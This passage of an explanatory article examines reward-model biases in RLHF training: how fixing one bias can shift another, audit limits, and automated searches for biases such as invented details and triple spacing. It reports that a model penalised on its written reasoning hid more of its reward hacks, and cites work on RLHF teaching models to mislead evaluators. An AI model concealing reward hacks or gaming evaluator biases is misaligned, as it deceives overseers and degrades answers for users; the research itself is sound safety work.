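A little algebra shows how a fix for length can increase confidence even if it leaves the reward for confidence alone. Suppose every answer has a length and a level of confidence, each following a bell curve in the starting policy. Measure both in standard deviations from the starting average, so that each has a variance of 1. Their correlation is −0.4, because hedges take up words and the longer answers therefore tend to be less confident. The evaluator's score is

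0.5 × length + 0.3 × confidence.

If the KL coefficient (1/β in the first section's RLHF formula) is 1, the formula multiplies each answer's probability by e^score and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

Take a single feature x first. Its bell curve is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Multiplying by e^(wx), where w is the feature's weight in the score, gives e^(−x²/2 + wx), which equals a constant times e^(−(x − w)²/2). That is the same bell curve with its centre moved from 0 to w. With several correlated features, the same calculation gives

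shift in the averages = covariance matrix × weights ÷ KL coefficient.

For the two features here, this becomes

shift in length = length weight − 0.4 × confidence weight

shift in confidence = confidence weight − 0.4 × length weight.

| | Length weight | Confidence weight | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.38 | +0.10 |
| Fix removes the length weight | 0 | 0.3 | −0.12 | +0.30 |
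| Penalty overshoots | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.62 | +0.50 |

Removing the weight on length triples the shift in confidence, even though the weight on confidence stays the same. The reward for length had limited that shift by favouring long answers, which contained hedges. Answers even end up shorter than they were before training, because confident answers tend to be short. A penalty that makes the weight on length negative, as a fixed penalty per token easily can, increases confidence further.

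The direction of the side effect depends on the sign of the correlation between length and confidence. If longer answers were more confident, with a correlation of +0.4, the same fix would reduce the shift in confidence from 0.50 to 0.30. If the two features were uncorrelated, confidence would shift by 0.30 with or without the fix. So fixing one bias increases another when the two features are negatively correlated in the policy's answers. Whether the outcome is worse overall depends on how much each feature harms the true reward.

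These numbers are only an illustration. With the actual KL coefficient of 0.02, the formula would multiply every shift by 50, which is far more than 600 steps of training could produce or real answers would have room for.

But correlations of this kind do occur. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in every post. Answers that endorsed the poster anyway were 125 characters shorter on average than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. By the logic of the example, a length penalty should make endorsements more common. Sycophancy did not increase in the training runs, but the test there was whether a model gives up a correct answer when challenged, which is a different behaviour. The link with length also depends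 on how endorsement is defined. It was indistinguishable from noise when the researchers classified the same answers by a separate one-word verdict on who was at fault.

### The precedent in image classification

Researchers encountered this problem earlier in image recognition. Image classifiers often rely on shortcuts, which are cues, such as the background, that predict the right label in the training images but not elsewhere. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues reported that reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. One of their benchmarks, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, the background and an object that appears with the car.

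Later work has confirmed the effect but gives a more limited account of it. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out when it occurs in a simple linear classifier. Each cue counts for or against the correct label according to its strength, and the classifier is right if the total is positive. Suppose the car has a strength of 1, the background 1.5 and the object 0.8. The table shows the total for each kind of image before and after a fix that makes the classifier ignore one shortcut.

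| Background | Object | No fix | Object ignored | Background ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helpful | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Helpful | Misleading | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Misleading | Helpful | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Misleading | Misleading | −1.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Ignoring the object makes the classifier fail on images with a misleading background and a helpful object, which it used to get right. The background's strength is still 1.5, but the object no longer compensates for misleading backgrounds, as it did by accident before the fix. On a benchmark, the classifier therefore appears to rely more on backgrounds than it used to. In the two-feature example, removing one weight similarly reveals the effect of another weight that hasn't changed.

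Alavi also proves that, for this kind of classifier, ignoring another shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group of images, and that developers don't need to fix every shortcut as long as the genuine cue is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined. In the example, ignoring the background is enough to get all four kinds of image right, so a list containing only the background would suffice.

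In simulations with 19,200 combinations of fixes and image groups, accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicted 99.4% of the time. The predicted pattern also appeared in deep networks that had to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial cues, such as a coloured tint or a border, and in a test built from real photographs. The full effect required a thorough fix. When Alavi edited only half of the simulated training examples, the classifier still relied partly on the supposedly fixed shortcuts, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

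It is less clear what happens in general when only known shortcuts are removed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that removing them can lead models to exploit others, possibly unknown ones. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, describes the effects of interactions between shortcuts as unknown.

Alavi's guarantee about the worst group does not apply to a policy that is still being trained. Fixing a classifier doesn't change the photographs it has to classify, but changing a policy's reward changes the answers it writes, and some of the new answers may be worse than any it wrote before.

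### A penalty on written reasoning

A recent incident at Google looks similar but involves a different kind of failure. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty affected the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty discouraged the model from disclosing its shortcuts, but training still rewarded it for taking them. This differs from an evaluator bias, which depends on a preference for some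 irrelevant feature of the answers.

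## Why a benchmark cannot tell a removed bias from a relocated one

Lamparth and colleagues found the overconfidence because they trained policies on the penalised scores and then measured something other than length. A standard reward-model benchmark involves no trained policy. Developers run the evaluator on the same audit data before and after a fix, and check that length affects its scores less and that accuracy has not dropped. Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test of this kind can distinguish a fix that removes a bias from one that moves it, however good the audit data are.

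### Linear reliance

The proof needs a measure of how much an evaluator depends on a feature. Take the evaluator's scores on the audit data and fit them by least squares with a weighted sum of the listed features. The weight on each feature is the evaluator's *linear reliance* on it. In matrix form,

g = (E[F Fᵀ])⁻¹ E[F r],

where F is the column of feature values for an answer, r is its score and E is the average over the audit data.

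Reliance differs from correlation because the fit holds the other features constant. In the two-feature example from the previous section, the score was 0.5 × length + 0.3 × confidence, so the reliance is 0.5 on length and 0.3 on confidence, regardless of how the two features are correlated.

The simplest single-bias fix is a projection, which subtracts the fitted contribution of the unwanted feature:

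new score = old score − (reliance on length) × length.

If the developers repeat the regression on the same audit data, the reliance on length will be exactly zero and the reliance on confidence will still be 0.3. A check of the targeted feature on this data will always pass, because the same data determined how much to subtract. The length penalty in the training runs has the same form, but the researchers chose the amount by hand.

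Real evaluators are not weighted sums of a few features, so their measured reliance on a feature depends on which answers the audit data contains. Lamparth and colleagues simulated an evaluator whose score also included the square of one irrelevant feature, which I will call length.

The evaluator, the starting policy and the true reward stayed the same, and only the average length of the audit answers changed. When the audit answers were as long as the policy's own, the measured reliance on length was 1.0, so the fix penalised length, and training on the fixed scores lowered true reward by 0.10. When the audit answers were 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the measured reliance was −1.4, so the fix rewarded length, and true reward rose by 0.14.

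Real audit sets can differ in similar ways. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Findeis and colleagues on two collections of human preferences. The rule "choose the more neutral answer" matched 58% of the relevant human choices in one collection and 41% in the other.

### Five possible outcomes

To classify a fix, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the original scores with one trained on the fixed scores, using the same starting point and KL coefficient for both. They look at the change in average true reward and the change in the average of every irrelevant feature that the fix did not target. The change in a feature's average is its *drift*.

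| True reward | No drift in other irrelevant features | Drift in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

A fix that removes part of a bias and relocates the rest is still an improvement, but some of the gain may hide a new problem that the next round of fixes will have to address.

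The definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because drift in either direction counts. When length and confidence are positively correlated, as in one variant of the two-feature example, removing the length weight makes confidence rise less. This would count as drift in the table, although the policy has become less biased. In the example of substitution in Lamparth and colleagues' proof, the other irrelevant feature also falls. If the sign of one correlation were reversed, that feature would rise and the proof would still hold.

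The harmful label also does not mean that the drift caused the harm. An irrelevant feature, by definition, does not affect true reward when the other features are held constant, so any loss must come from something else that the fix changed.

### Identical audit scores, different outcomes

The impossibility theorem covers every test that uses only audit data, including ranking accuracy, win rates, separate scores for plain and stylish answers, and any combination of these. It holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every audit answer. Lamparth and colleagues hold the evaluator, the fix, the audit data and the KL coefficient constant and construct four starting policies. Every such test gives the same result for all four, but the fix produces a success with one policy, a contaminated success with another, substitution with a third and overcorrection with the fourth.

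This is possible because the audit does not use the starting policy. In the two-feature example, the correlation of −0.4 between length and confidence was a property of the policy's answers. Suppose a second policy produces answers in which the two are uncorrelated, and developers test the evaluator on a benchmark whose answers came from neither policy. The audit results are the same for both policies, but removing the length weight triples the shift in confidence for the first and does not change it for the second.

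Suppose the score has a third feature, quality, so that it equals 0.5 × length + 0.3 × confidence + quality, and true reward is quality alone. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated with each other. The fix again removes the length weight, and the KL coefficient is 1. By the formula in the previous section, each of confidence and quality then changes by −0.5 times its own correlation with length in the starting policy.

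| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.20 | Success |
| B | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.20 | +0.20 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.20 | −0.20 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.20 | Overcorrection |

Lamparth and colleagues' proof has the same structure with different numbers. The fix helps policies whose longer answers tend to be worse and harms those whose longer answers tend to be better. A bigger benchmark, even one with new sycophancy questions, would not help because it would still contain no information about the policy.

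Tests that compare only the order of scores also miss changes in their scale. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but in RLHF it has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient. Fixing a bias tends to change the spread of the scores. If the three features are independent in the audit data, removing the length weight reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1.16 to 1.04. Developers who use PPO commonly rescale scores during training, and restoring the old spread would multiply the remaining weights by 1.11, raising the weight on confidence from 0.30 to 0.33.

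### How much an audit can still tell

The theorem proves that audit scores cannot determine the outcome of a fix, but they can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with increasing amounts of label noise, then optimised policies against them. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. But these reward models differed widely in quality, whereas a fix usually changes accuracy by a point or two, and an audit may miss differences that small even when they matter for the resulting policy. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment in which retraining a reward model to be more consistent changed its accuracy by at most one point, but human raters found the resulting policy clearly more useful.

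The theorem's proof requires audit data that differ from the starting policy's answers, so it does not cover audits that use a sample of those answers. With such a sample and the KL coefficient k, developers can predict the trained policy without training it. They weight each answer by e^(score/k), once with the original scores and once with the fixed ones, and compare the weighted averages of true reward and of each feature.

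Reweighting works only for mild optimisation, because a strongly optimised policy writes answers that the starting policy almost never produced. If training moves a normally distributed feature by one standard deviation, 10,000 reweighted answers are about as informative as 3,700 answers from the trained policy. That number falls to about 180 after a move of two standard deviations, and to only one after three.

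### A sufficient test, but only for listed features

A second theorem shows that the tester can always identify the outcome if they also have answers from both trained policies and know the true reward and the irrelevant features of each answer. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by the changes that these answers reveal.

The test's result depends on the chosen measure of true reward and the list of irrelevant features. Lamparth and colleagues classed their λ = 8 training runs as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as true reward and counting confidence as an irrelevant feature. Other choices would have given the same runs different labels.

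| Features on the list | True reward measured by TriviaQA | True reward measured by MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and sycophancy | Harmful substitution | Neutral substitution |
| Sycophancy only | Overcorrection | No effect |

An incomplete list of features can let a harmful fix pass as a success, because nobody can measure true reward directly. Developers instead use accuracy on a particular set of questions or the verdicts of an AI judge, and the judge may favour the feature that the policy has moved to. Testers would then notice the harm only if that feature were on their list. If they could measure the change in true reward, which does not depend on the list, a missing feature could still make a contaminated success look clean, but it could not make a harmful fix look helpful.

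Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that even properly testing a fix for several biases on policy outputs can certify only "no substitution within the measured panel". The theorem therefore shows where to look for drift, but not which features to look for.

Checking a longer list of features also raises the chance of a false alarm, because measurements are noisy. Lamparth and colleagues count a feature as drifting if its change is statistically significant, without correcting for the number of features. With ten independent features and the usual 5% threshold, a fix that moved none of them would still appear to cause drift in at least one of them about 40% of the time. They accept these false alarms to miss fewer real cases. A small experiment may still miss real drift because it has too few answers.

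### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to certify a success by their standard. The works fall into three groups:

- In five, true reward fell in at least one setting.
- Twelve others reported gains on policy outputs but did not measure drift across a stated list of other features.
- The remaining thirteen did not measure or isolate the effect of the fix on a policy's true reward.

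Two of the five with losses are Singhal and colleagues' balanced training data and Bu and colleagues' re-test of the same idea. The third is the length penalty that Park and colleagues added to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The last two are the calibration method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) and Fein and colleagues' probe removal. Lamparth and colleagues found the losses for these last two in their own re-test.

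| Fix | Evidence of a loss | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data, Singhal and colleagues | Won 44% against the ordinary policy on dialogue | Won 57% on technical questions |
| Balanced data, re-test by Bu and colleagues | Won 25% and lost 45% against the ordinary policy | Their own, more flexible length fix won 37% and lost 28% |
| Length penalty in DPO, Park and colleagues | Win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45% at one KL setting | Changes at other settings were within the noise |
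| Calibration | Slightly worse picks with two of five reward models | Slightly better picks with two; gains in all the original tests |
| Probe removal | Worse picks with one of five reward models | Better picks with four |

Most of these fixes also led to some improvement, and some of the losses are small or uncertain. Park and colleagues described their drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. More importantly, none of the five works measured the other features well enough to distinguish overcorrection from substitution. The survey therefore contains evidence that fixes can do harm, but no demonstrated case of substitution.

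The twelve works with gains deserve a more favourable reading than "not certified" suggests. Some gains were large. In the work by Liu and colleagues, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33% to 52%. A missing measurement is not evidence that a fix failed, and all twelve fixes may have improved their policies. Three of the works did track length, and one of these, by Srivastava and colleagues, also tracked refusals. There, policy outputs selected with the fixed reward model refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 points more often, a small increase compared with the gains.

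Developers usually test their own fixes, and independent results can be less favourable. Chen and colleagues built a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, and reported that it produced better policies at equal length. When Bu and colleagues re-implemented it, their policy did no better than the ordinary one. However, they compared the policies at the same training step rather than at the same length.

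### What developers should report

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a fix should:

1. Use the fixed evaluator for best-of-N or a short training run, and report the changes in true reward and in other features. The minimum list is length, confidence and sycophancy.
2. Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.
3. Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the fix.
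4. Fit the fix on more than one kind of audit data, such as human and AI preferences, and check whether the outcome changes.
5. Try weaker versions of the fix if true reward does not rise. If a partial fix beats no fix, the full one was too strong. If no strength helps, the fix has probably removed something useful.
6. State which features were on the list, and claim no more than that nothing moved within it.

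Lamparth and colleagues ask benchmark developers to add policy outputs as well, since few researchers developing new methods will build this infrastructure alone. This need not be expensive for small models, as the team trained theirs on single rented GPUs. But their own experiments do not meet the full standard, because the training runs used only one starting policy, and the re-test of calibration and probe removal did not measure drift in other features or try weaker versions.

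The framework can miss biases too. It compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on hard questions and equally underconfident on easy ones. It also treats each feature as wholly relevant or wholly irrelevant, but some features, such as length, are often partly useful. It generally counts such features as relevant, so it doesn't record harmful drift towards them. Nobody appears to have published a reply to the theorems.

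Lamparth and colleagues suggest filling the list with biases that automated searches find in each reward model, so that it depends less on what researchers already suspect. These findings would still come from audit data, so developers would have to measure each bias again in the answers of a trained policy.

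## An evolutionary search for biases in a leading reward model

The kinds of features that Lamparth and colleagues want developers to check have usually been found by people who happened to notice something odd. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to find them instead. Their search generates candidate features that a reward model might wrongly favour, tests them, and keeps refining the ones that the tests support.

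They ran it on Skywork-V2-8B, a demanding target from the same family as three of the reward models in the length tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the family on 26 million preference pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they report that their 8-billion-parameter model beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks, and they list resistance to stylistic biases among its strengths.

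### A bias as a disagreement between two models

An automated search needs some way to tell a bias from a justified preference. Wang and colleagues use a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an AI judge. For any feature A, they build counterfactual pairs by adding A to existing answers, and then calculate two numbers:

reward difference = average of (score with A − score without A)

judge win rate = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A.

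The feature counts as a bias if responses with it score higher under the reward model but have a judge win rate below 50%.

Wang and colleagues considered a simpler definition, which compares the average score of answers that happen to contain A with the average score of those that don't. They rejected it as impractical because a rare feature might appear in almost none of the sampled answers.

### The search loop

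Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand, such as Python debugging, dream interpretation and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory. A language model generated user prompts for each. The search then runs separately on every topic:

1. **Sample.** Six language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. **Propose.** A language model sees several scored answers to the same prompt and names features that are more common at one end of the scale. The scores it sees are reversed, so the answers that look worst to it are really the ones the reward model liked best. This steers it towards undesirable features. The search starts with 64 of them.
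3. **Rewrite and measure.** A language model adds each feature to sampled answers while changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and the judge compares them.
4. **Select.** The search drops features that the reward model does not favour, up to 40% of the total, and then features that the judge likes, up to 30%. From the rest it keeps the 16 with the best trade-off between the two measures.
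5. **Mutate.** A language model writes four variations on each survivor, with the feature's history in view. The survivors and their variations go back to step 3.

After five rounds, ten of the 320 features considered remain for each topic. The 320 are the original 64 plus 64 variations from each of the four later rounds.

Step 4 trades off the two measures by comparing features on both at once. Three features from the conspiracy topic illustrate this rule. Their figures are averages over the final tests.

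| Feature added to the answer | Reward difference | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | +2.82 | 21% |
| Encourages the user to gather evidence | +1.21 | 33% |
| Praises vigilance as responsible scepticism | +0.56 | 22% |

The first feature has the highest reward difference and the lowest win rate, so the search would take it first. Neither of the remaining two is better than the other on both measures, so they form the next group. If the search had room for only one of them, it would take the one with the higher reward difference.

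### Ten biases that passed

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues tested them on new prompts with three rewriters: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each rewriter produced about 250 pairs per feature. A candidate had to show an effect with at least two of the three, because a single rewriter might also make some other change that raises the reward model's score.

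To apply this rule, the researchers take the middle of the three p-values and double it. They then multiply the result by 17, a Bonferroni correction for testing 17 features, and require the final value to be below 0.01. For example, a middle p-value of 0.0001 becomes 0.0034 and passes, while 0.001 becomes 0.034 and fails.

Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The ranges below cover the three rewriters.

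| Topic | Feature | Reward difference | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| The model's consciousness | Brief clarifications in brackets | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to "continuously learn" | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Political opinions | Opening statement that the AI is objective and unbiased | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36–41% |
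| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Praise for vigilance | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Suggestion to see a mental health professional | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11–55% |
| Unethical behaviour | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | +0.58 to +2.07 | 12–33% |
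| Unethical behaviour | Common mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |

Since a one-point gap already corresponds to a 73% preference, these are sizeable effects for small edits.

The rejected candidates show why several rewriters are useful. Long, multi-sentence bullet points in answers about TikTok ideas raised the score by 6.37 points with one rewriter but only 0.27 and 0.99 with the others. The first rewriter probably also changed something else that raised the score.

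### Triple spaces

In the strangest result, Skywork-V2-8B gives some answers higher scores when three spaces separate every pair of words. The judge preferred normal spacing 98% of the time. None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, so the proposing model could not have found the feature in them. The search reached it through four generations of descriptions.

Wang and colleagues then added triple spaces to answers on all 20 topics. This selection shows how much the effect varied.

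| Topic | Reward difference for triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy beliefs | +2.37 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Political opinions | +1.39 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| Everyday how-to guides | +0.25 |
| School maths | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

The reward model clearly favoured triple spaces on 11 of the 20 topics and clearly penalised them on seven. The average over all topics is only +0.07, so a test that pooled them would have found almost no effect. This supports Wang and colleagues' decision to search each topic separately. The variation also complicates any fix, because removing all sensitivity to spacing would remove the justified penalty on emails and code too.

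### Invented details

Some candidates looked like special cases of a broader bias. For example, one prompt asked whether a newspaper had corrected a poll only on its website. The original answer was that the model had no information about specific articles. The rewritten version added a denial from the paper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", whom the rewriter had made up.

Wang and colleagues tested the broader feature, invented details, using a description they had written before seeing the test results. They told the rewriters to keep the answer's length and tone, and not to turn a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal. Invented details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, although the judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to a 93% chance that an annotator would choose the version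 with invented details. This finding has the most obvious potential for harm, because a policy that learned to exploit the bias would make up evidence.

The cause is unclear. Wang and colleagues' speculation draws on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which reported that ordinary RLHF can make models better at convincing human evaluators of wrong answers. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that problems in the experimental set-up probably inflated those effects, but accepts that the underlying risk is plausible.

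### Whether the rewriters changed something else

All these numbers depend on the two versions of an answer differing only in the feature under test. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed how this condition can fail. They took film reviews, added typos to 30% of the words in those that began with a vowel, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that its first letter changed from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, though it wasn't asked to. In one case the original review scored −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score by two points.

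Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o changed the same review back to a vowel, it still had no typos and scored −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is therefore zero, which is correct. Across the whole data set, comparing rewrites with originals showed a false effect that grew as the researchers added more typos, while the effect measured between the two rewrites stayed near zero.

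Wang and colleagues compare originals with single rewrites, so this error could affect their figures. They did tell the rewriters not to correct mistakes. GPT-5-mini also rated most pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the feature, although it had written some of the rewrites itself. Requiring agreement between rewriters removes the quirks of any one of them, but not unintended changes that all three tend to make.

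The published examples may show one such habit. Many of the original answers are bare refusals, so adding almost anything makes them much longer. When a user asked how to sneak into a concert, the original answer was "I can't fulfill that request." The version that added common mistakes that get people caught had 29 words instead of five, even though the instructions were to keep the length about the same. Some of the findings on conspiracy theories and unethical behaviour may therefore partly reflect a preference for fuller refusals.

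This objection is weaker for the triple-space result. The three rewriters produced nearly identical distributions of reward differences, and generally tidying the text would not raise scores on one topic and lower them on another.

A stricter check is to remove a feature as well as add it. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested each explanation by adding the feature it named to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Depending on the models involved, adding the feature raised the score in 53 to 65% of cases, but only 38 to 48% of explanations passed both tests. About a quarter of the features that passed the addition test therefore failed the removal test. Each test used a single pair of answers, so the failure rate should be lower for Wang and colleagues'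 results, which are averages, but Wang and colleagues only tested adding features.

### What the search misses

To estimate how many biases the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted some. They chose three features that a simple text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and bulleted or numbered lists. They used the same reward model in both roles. When an answer had the planted feature, they added a fixed bonus to its score in the first role and subtracted the same amount in the second. They also added random noise to both scores to represent other influences. Then they checked whether the proposal step named the planted feature.

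It often did, even when the noise was far larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues conclude that the search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. But they note that the proposing model evidently also suggests features that don't separate high scores from low ones. If it names lists and headings when the scores contain almost no information about them, it may be relying on prior knowledge that these are common biases. A harder test would plant a bias that nobody has written about.

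The proposing model was much more successful when a good share of the sampled answers had the feature and a good share lacked it. If half of all answers to a prompt have the feature, a sample of eight has a 99% chance of including both kinds. If only 1% have it, the chance is 8%. Mutation can reach some features that are absent from the samples, as it did with triple spaces, but the planted-bias test covered only the proposal step. Each setting also had just ten trials, so eight successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

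Wang and colleagues also tested whether repeated rounds improve the search. They compared three ways of using a total of 320 features: five rounds with four variations per survivor, three rounds with eight, and a single round. The single round generates all 320 at the start and keeps the best, which is best-of-N applied to features instead of answers.

To compare the results, they added up the reward differences of the surviving features, counting a feature less the more it resembled a stronger one. If two features have reward differences of 3 and 2 and a similarity of 0.9, the second counts for a tenth of its value, and the total is 3.2. At a similarity of 0.2, the total is 4.6.

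Five rounds did best, three came second and one came last. But cost limited the researchers to one run per setting, and only six topics yielded any features that passed the filters. They say that firm conclusions would need more runs. The abstract of *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* is less cautious. The version at the 2026 ICML conference kept the preprint's wording that evolutionary search "outperforms" flat search, whereas the version listed at another conference, ICLR, said only that iteration "provides benefits".

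For the 13 topics without a candidate, the reward model may have no strong biases, or the search may have failed to find them. Wang and colleagues think they have probably not exhausted the possibilities. They tested only the Skywork-V2 family, mainly because calls to the judge were expensive.

### Who decides that a preference is a bias

One of the rejected candidates shows a gap in the definition of bias. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised its score by 0.88 to 0.96 points with all three rewriters. The judge showed no preference, with a win rate of 50%, so the phrase did not count as a bias. But the phrase adds nothing to the answer, so a reward model that gives it almost a point is biased in the ordinary sense, and a policy could easily learn to add it everywhere.

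Biases that the judge shares are a bigger problem, because the search discards them. The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured sycophantic answers much more than people did. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same bias, step 4 would tend to discard sycophancy, however strongly the reward model favoured it.

Shared preferences are especially likely here because AI judges labelled much of Skywork-V2-8B's training data. Liu and colleagues first had language models label pairs, using human-labelled examples as a guide. They then expanded the collection to its full size without further human annotation, using language models and earlier reward models to decide which pairs to keep. Any preference those judges shared could have passed into the reward model.

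Replacing the judge with one from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges on several preference data sets and found that the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. A stronger judge may not be more independent either, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) showed that when a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as correct. The last two results come from questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about style.

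The definition can also flag preferences worth keeping. The suggestion to see a mental health professional had one of the largest reward differences of any feature. In the published examples, the judge's preference against it is easy to understand. One user insisted that the rapper Tupac Shakur was alive in Cuba, and the rewritten answer refused to help and suggested professional support if the topic was causing distress. That is condescending to someone who is wrong about a celebrity, but the same suggestion could be the most important part of an answer to someone whose beliefs are frightening them. Developers could do real damage by training the reward model to penalise it in general.

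He and colleagues instead treat a feature as a potential bias if it appears unrelated to the substance of an answer. They filtered the candidates with a language model, GPT-5.5, so the decision still depends on a model's judgment of what matters in an answer. They derived six suspect features from 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. One is assertive wording, and another is a precise statement of uncertainty, which they say can make an answer look more credible than it is.

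He and colleagues then trained reward models to reject answers with these features. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of reward-hacking examples, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, while training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. For a small Skywork-V2 model, the targeted data did only 0.4 points better than the ordinary data. They did not train a policy on the new scores. Penalizing stated uncertainty is risky because several reward models already give lower scores to hedged answers.

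BiasScope, a related search for biases in AI judges, checks its candidates differently, but any automated search needs some standard for what makes an answer better. Wang and colleagues recommend that people inspect the final features and the rewritten pairs. This is manageable for 17 candidates, but inspecting them can't recover any that the judge has already removed.

### Whether a policy would ever learn them

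Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on Skywork-V2-8B's scores might never pick up some of these biases. Triple spaces did not occur in the sampled answers, and optimisation does little to amplify a feature that the policy almost never writes. A policy is much more likely to produce a quotation from an official or a suggestion to seek help. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy to test this, but they argue that unlikely biases are still worth knowing about because it is hard to predict which ones a policy will pick up during optimisation.

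An experiment with planted preferences suggests that a policy can learn a much weaker form of its reward model's bias. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) trained reward models to favour odd patterns, such as a string of emojis, whenever a document contained a rare marker. They then trained policies on the reward models' scores. The policies acquired the preference at only about 17 to 23% of its strength in the reward model. The patterns were deliberately obscure and applied only in rare circumstances, so the figure may not hold for a bias that affects ordinary answers.

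A search based on counterfactual pairs can also miss a word that selection with the reward model makes more common. In a test described in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), several public reward models scored pairs of similar answers with and without the word "AI", and on average they gave the version with the word a lower score. The search would therefore not flag the word, but selection with these reward models could still make it more common if the policy's better answers tended to contain it.

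## A search that grows its own list of judge biases

Unlike Wang and colleagues' search, which starts without a list of biases, *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts with seven known biases of AI judges: length, position, authority, sentiment, compassion-fade, fallacy-oversight and refinement-awareness. All seven are also in CALM. *BiasScope* then uses language models to analyze a judge's mistakes and add new biases to the list.

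### How the list grows

BiasScope uses two models. One is the judge under study. The other, called the teacher, does the rewriting and the analysis. In the main experiments the teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each round has six steps:

1. The teacher goes through RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts with a better and a worse answer to each. For every pair it draws a bias from the list and rewrites the worse answer to appeal to a judge with that bias, while keeping the answer's final result.
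2. The judge chooses between the two answers and gives its reasoning. The search keeps the pairs that the judge got wrong.
3. The judge explains each wrong choice again in more depth. Lai and colleagues expect a longer defence of a mistake to reveal more about its cause.
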